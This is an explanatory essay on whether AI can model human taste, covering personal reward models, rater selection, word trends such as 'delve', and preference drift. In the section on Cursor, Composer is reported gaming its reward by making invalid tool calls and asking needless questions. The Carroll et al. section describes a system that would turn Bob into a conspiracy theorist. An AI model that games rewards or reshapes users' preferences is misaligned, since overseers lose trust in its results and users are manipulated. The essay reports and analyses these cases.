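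Prediction error that remains as AI systems improve is evidence of a permanent gap between AI and human taste only if it is larger than people's own inconsistency can explain. Abe and colleagues suggest that any such error may reflect something irreducibly unique about human aesthetic experience. But in the example, even a perfect predictor has an error of 0.48, which comes entirely from the person's inconsistency.

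### What personal models cost in feedback

Each Tokyo model needed 255 ratings from the person whose taste it was learning. Few people would rate that many photographs before using an app. The computing was comparatively cheap, at about $8 per person for the language models used to find features.

Peng and colleagues also trained a personal model for each designer on 360 of that designer's choices. These models predicted the designers' other choices correctly 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on all 20 designers' choices, which had 20 times as much data. Personalising the model added only about three more correct predictions for every 120 pairs. Each designer had spent about 90 minutes making the choices.

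Even a model that ignores individual differences could in principle get much closer to the 75% limit than 57.5%. So most of the shared model's errors probably come from wrongly predicting which screen is more popular, and better general judgement might help more than personalisation.

A personal model can need less feedback if it starts from what other people like. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PALATE*, used this approach to choose between retouched versions of a portrait. In simplified form,

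score for a user = general score + group score + personal adjustment

The general score is the same for everyone, and the group score is shared by users with similar tastes. The personal adjustment takes 128 numbers, or 512 bytes, so a company could store adjustments for a million users in 512 megabytes. The system only picks the version of a portrait that each user is likely to prefer. It doesn't change the program that edits the portraits, so it can't help if none of the versions suits the user.

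To train and test the system, 25 volunteers ranked three professional edits of each of 1,000 portraits. The researchers tested it on portraits and volunteers left out of training. The general score alone predicted which of two edits a volunteer preferred 71.8% of the time. Adding the right group score raised this to 72.8%, while adding the wrong one lowered it to 69.9%. The best existing reward model they tested, PickScore, reached 58.1%.

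Adding a personal adjustment based on 50 rankings from a new user raised accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points. A simpler way of fitting the adjustment made predictions worse, because it fitted chance variation in a few rankings rather than the user's taste. Real users might not fit into groups as neatly as the volunteers, who made their rankings under five predefined aesthetic styles. Still, nearly all of the system's success came from learning what many people prefer.

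Fan and colleagues applied a similar idea to individual researchers' taste in research proposals. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. It starts with weights that represent the research community's preferences, although the training labels for this stage came from language models. It then adjusts the weights for each researcher, since two researchers could agree that one proposal is more novel and another more widely applicable, but choose differently because they value these qualities differently. It also adds rules for cases that fixed weights don't cover.

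Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 10 to test it. The score ran from 0 to 1, counted choices more when people were confident about them, and required the system to make the same choice when the proposals swapped places. The system scored 0.680 with the community's preferences alone, 0.679 with only the weights changed, and 0.693 with personal rules added. The improvement of 0.013 is equivalent to about one of the 70 test comparisons.

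The average may hide larger differences between people. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no shared ranking could have been right for both. The system with personal rules predicted more of these conflicting choices than the one with adjusted weights alone. Personal feedback may be most valuable to people with unusual tastes, who gain little from a model of what everyone else likes.

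A company that builds personal models also needs feedback from each new customer, even if its existing customers' tastes never change. But each customer could stop giving feedback once the model predicted their taste well enough. By contrast, a company can use one panel's ratings for all of its customers. The ten designers in Zhu and colleagues' study worked for about 145 hours in total at around $90 an hour, so their ratings cost roughly $13,000.

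### Choosing raters for a shared standard

A personal model makes sense when someone wants a portrait edited for their own album. It is less useful for a poster that thousands of people will see, because the developer still has to decide whose preferences should count. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters that can help with this choice: they may extend the developer's judgement to more cases, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide. Evidence can concern either facts or people's preferences, so there are four cases in all.

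| Role | Whom to choose | A question that fits | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which output best fits company policy? | Some raters have misjudged what the developer wants |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this output true? | Some raters are mistaken |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | People have different preferences |
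| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | The group has a real decision to make |

An alpha of 0.25 would therefore be a problem if the designers were supposed to copy one art director's taste, but not if they were supposed to show what designers like.

The role also affects how developers should combine the ratings. Coyne thinks a simple verdict is usually enough for extension and for evidence about facts. For evidence about preferences, developers should keep the proportions, because a 60–40 split and a unanimous vote reflect different public preferences. When the role is authority, fairness also matters. Majority rule is a natural starting point, but a minority that loses every vote may have good reason to object.

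Authority is also the hardest role to justify. A company can't give raters the right to decide for the public just by paying them. Coyne argues that a group of raters could have this authority if it were randomly chosen or representative, and if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. Five designers recruited through a hiring platform could provide evidence about what designers prefer, but they couldn't speak for everyone who will see a poster.

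OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors the extension role, but some developers have chosen other roles. Anthropic researchers in a 2022 project let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't remove people for disagreeing. Coyne treats this as a case of evidence. He discusses "jury learning" as an example of authority. In jury learning, a model predicts how each rater would vote, and the developer chooses which kinds of people sit on the jury. This avoids averaging all the raters, but whoever selects the jury has considerable power over the result.

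Developers can mix up the roles. A company might recruit a varied panel to find out what the public thinks, then remove members who disagree with its own staff. Vague instructions can also cause confusion. If a company asks raters only which poster is better, one may choose her favourite, another may choose what the client would like, and a third may guess what the public would prefer. They would then disagree partly because they were answering different questions, and more ratings wouldn't fix that.

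Coyne also warns that a company could use raters to avoid responsibility. It might say that independent experts or the public chose how its model behaves, even though it kept most of the control by selecting the raters, writing their instructions and overruling them when it disagreed.

His main recommendation is to choose raters separately for each part of a task. For a concert poster, a careful proofreader can check whether the date is right. The orchestra's art director can decide whether the colours suit its style, or ask designers to apply the same standard to other posters. If the orchestra wants to know whether the poster will attract people who have never been to a concert, it should ask a sample of those people, whatever the art director thinks of their taste.

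## Whether human taste moves after training ends

Even the right raters can tell a developer only what they prefer at the time. The continuing-feedback claim, that a model trained on their answers will fall behind human taste, is true only if people's preferences later change in ways the model doesn't predict.

People's ratings can change for at least four reasons. A reader may prefer poem A on Monday and poem B on Friday because she is tired, even though her taste hasn't changed. Fashions may change for reasons unrelated to AI. People may turn against a style because they associate it with AI, or they may come to like AI's style because they see so much of it. New ratings can help a model keep up with fashion, but they contain as much random variation as the old ones did.

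### The rise and fall of "delve"

Research papers provide some of the best evidence that people react against AI's style. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted to arXiv between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified several words, such as "intricate" and "pivotal", as signs of ChatGPT use. Almost at once, these words and "delve" began to appear less often. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think authors started avoiding words with a bad reputation, but didn't worry about a word as common as "significant".

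*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in the full text of papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. But "underscore", another word that researchers associate with AI, kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23.

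It is hard to explain why authors would remove one of these words and keep the other. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that biomedical papers using one had become much more likely to use the other. The correlation rose from 0.018 in 2022 to 0.311 in 2024, which suggests that both words came from the same tools. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) points out that such words may also become rarer because authors switch models or developers adjust existing ones. Geng and Trotta reject the idea that GPT-4o's release in May 2024 caused the initial fall, since the fall began in April. But this doesn't rule out newer models as the reason "delve" was still rare in 2026.

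An author may delete "delve" because she fears that reviewers will accuse her of using ChatGPT, not because she dislikes the word. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using four suspicious words, the words became less frequent but didn't disappear. An author can therefore hide some signs of AI with a short instruction, even if her taste in prose hasn't changed.

People's reactions to AI art also depend on whether they recognise it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures were human-made and named their favourite. AI had made 26 of the pictures, so someone choosing at random would pick an AI picture 52% of the time. The people most negative about AI art chose an AI picture 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the most positive. When the negative group chose an AI picture, they were more likely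 to believe that a person had made it. The study doesn't establish whether this belief led them to like the picture or the other way round.

### How AI's habits spread to people

Other experiments have found people moving towards AI's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian and American participants wrote with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made writing more similar within each national group. This could happen without any change in taste, because people who accept the same suggestions produce similar text.

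*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a better test because it measured whether the similarity lasted after people stopped using AI. In the study, 61 students did creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an object, and about half of them used ChatGPT for five days. Thirty days after the experiment, all the students worked without it, and the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 for the other students. The two groups had been nearly equal at the start.

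Liu and colleagues also asked the students to choose their own most creative idea, then compared the choice with independent raters' scores. This came closer to measuring taste, and the ChatGPT users were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at choosing. The sample was small, but the experiment suggests that AI had a lasting effect on the ideas people produced. It provides no good evidence that AI changed their judgement.

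Kosch and colleagues describe a study by Yakura and others, which found that words AI models use unusually often were becoming more common in unscripted academic podcasts. The researchers linked this to ChatGPT by comparing the trend with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Speakers can't paste in a model's text during a conversation, so some of them had probably picked up the words. Kosch and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 1,506 people used a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. It affected both what they wrote and what they later said they believed. This is evidence that a writing tool can change opinions, so it might change taste too.

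In *But where does taste come from?* (2026), the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber argues that using AI weakens people's taste by making them "nose-blind" to its faults. She quotes a blogger who found, after a year of working with AI tools, that their cadence had entered his own writing. When readers complained about one of his posts, he reread it and was appalled. His account supports her claim about habits, but it also suggests that he could still recognise bad writing once he looked for it.

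The CHI papers show that AI's influence needn't make everyone's prose the same. The papers' vocabulary became more varied after 2023. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose slightly between 2021 and 2025, but the rise began before authors could have used ChatGPT, and the share returned to its earlier level in 2026.

### Telling change from random variation

To look for a change in taste, researchers need to check whether a person's ratings of the same item differ more after a longer gap. A difference between the first and second ratings doesn't by itself show that the person's taste has changed.

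Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently people make moral choices in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the decision was difficult.

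Suppose someone gives her usual answer 90% of the time, and her exceptions are random. Two of her answers to the same question will differ

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of the time, whether she gives them a week or ten years apart. Now suppose that 5% of her underlying preferences reverse during a year. Answers a year apart will differ

0.95 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.82 = 21.2%

of the time. A researcher who saw only the 21.2% might think that a fifth of her preferences had changed, when the true share was a twentieth.

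Keswani and colleagues found some sign of change beyond random variation. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. For the people with the least stable answers, a model trained on one session usually predicted choices less accurately the further they were from that session. But these people may have become more careless rather than changed their values. Others came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or because they were tired. The researchers accept that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

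To choose a good training method, a developer needs to know whether human taste changes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a version of Direct Preference Optimization that gives older ratings less weight. If a rating lost a tenth of its weight each month, a year-old rating would count for about 28% as much as a new one. Giving old ratings less weight makes sense if people have changed their minds, but if they have only answered inconsistently, it discards evidence that would help average out the noise.

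### How fast a model would fall behind

Suppose an AI judge agrees with people on 83% of pairs of poems, then stops receiving new data. Over the next year, people's preferences reverse on 5% of the pairs. If the reversals have nothing to do with the judge's errors, it will still be right on 95% of the pairs it had right, and it will become right on 5% of those it had wrong:

0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.05 = 79.7%

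The judge loses 3.3 percentage points in the first year. If preferences keep reversing at this rate, its accuracy after *n* years will be

0.5 + 0.33 × 0.9^n

which is about 69.5% after five years. It approaches 50%, because eventually the old preferences say nothing about the new ones.

The result depends heavily on which preferences reverse. People may be most likely to change their minds about close calls. If the judge had been right on only half of the reversed pairs, it would gain as many correct answers as it lost, and its accuracy would stay at 83%. But if people turned against a style the judge had learned to favour, it might have been right on all of the reversed pairs, and its accuracy would then fall to 78%.

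The example's 5% is an assumption. Researchers have much better evidence about how writing changes than about how often people's preferences reverse. Keswani and colleagues measured changes in moral choices over days, so their results can't be used to estimate a yearly rate for taste. The CHI papers cover 44 years, but they record what people wrote and editors published, not what readers would have preferred in a blind test.

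Most of the change in those papers was slow. The passive voice fell from 179 uses per 10,000 words in 1982 to 95 in 2026, an average decline of about 1.4% a year. The decline is clearly a matter of fashion, since it began decades before ChatGPT. Authors' references to themselves roughly doubled by 2023 and then declined, so past trends don't always predict future ones.

Writing style has changed faster recently. Kosch and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a conference paper was published in the three years before 2024 or in the next three, using only common words such as "of" and "this". Given one paper from each period, it identified the later one about 86% of the time, compared with 58% in the same test around 2014 and 50% for guessing. AI tools may explain part of this, but the conference also nearly tripled in size and attracted new authors. The trend towards longer words began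 around 2021 or 2022, before authors could have used these tools.

Training on older data seems to hurt some AI judges more than others. The citation judge kept its accuracy on the following year's papers, but the model trained on older management articles did worse on recent ones. Neither result separates changes in taste from changes in what researchers write about.

### Two reasons to collect new ratings

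Tuning changes how a language model writes, so its developer needs ratings of the latest outputs even if nobody's taste has changed. For this reason, Anthropic updated its reward models and assistants about once a week with fresh human ratings in 2022, and Meta collected its Llama 2 ratings in stages. These schedules are not evidence that human taste changes every week.

A developer can check whether taste has changed too by asking people similar to the original raters to rate some of the old pairs of outputs again. If the reward model predicts the new ratings less accurately than the old ones, people's preferences may have changed. If it predicts both equally well but does badly on the latest outputs, the problem is that the language model now writes differently. The developer would need to give raters the same instructions as before and allow for random variation.

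Some products collect this feedback from ordinary use. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains it on whether users accept or reject suggestions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25, while showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

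0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect data for the next. The company needed fresh data even if programmers' preferences hadn't changed, because the training method works only with suggestions from the version it is updating.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, as a good editor would, rather than from writing better ones.

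Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Frequent feedback also gave Composer new ways to score well without helping. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. The company noticed and changed the rewards, so people still had to supervise the system even though it was learning from users all day.

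### When AI changes what people want

Retraining works best if people's preferences change independently of the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when the system can change them. Most training methods assume that one fixed reward function represents what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a different reward function for each state of mind, and let the AI's actions move the person between states.

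In one example, an AI system repeatedly decides whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially dislikes them and gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later one a score of +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories *n* times in a row is worth

−100 + 100(n − 1)

This comes to 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's total score over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he didn't want this at the start.

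The developer could instead judge everything by the preferences Bob had when training began. That would protect him if he had not yet seen the conspiracy theories. If he had, the system would try to keep him a conspiracy theorist even if he later lost interest. Collecting new ratings might not help, because Bob would honestly say that he wanted more conspiracy theories.

Using a person's original preferences can also lead an AI to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he was unhappy.

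Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences an AI should serve, and find problems with all of them. For example, a system that considers only its next action can't plan to change someone gradually, but it may still show clickbait that makes the person trust it less later. Another approach lets the AI influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. This protects the person, but it can also rule out almost anything useful. It could stop an AI from teaching a student a poem that she dislikes at first but is later glad to have studied.

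The same problem could arise with visual taste. Fast Company reports that the aesthetic built into Anthropic's Claude Design is already spreading across the internet. A default style can spread just because it is convenient, so this doesn't show that people have come to like it. But they might get used to it and start choosing it in blind comparisons.

Suppose a design model matches people's choices 70% of the time at release and 80% a year later, after its developer has retrained it. The improvement may mean it has learned more about human taste. To check, the developer could test an unchanged copy of the original model on the same pairs of designs. If the copy also matches people's new choices 80% of the time, the people have changed, because the copy couldn't have learned anything.

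Even then, the developer would need to check whether AI caused the change. It would help to compare people who had seen many AI designs with similar people who had seen few, although the second group may become hard to find. If exposure to the model's designs did change people's taste, the smaller gap would mean that people really agreed with the model more, but it would not show that the model had become a better judge of design.
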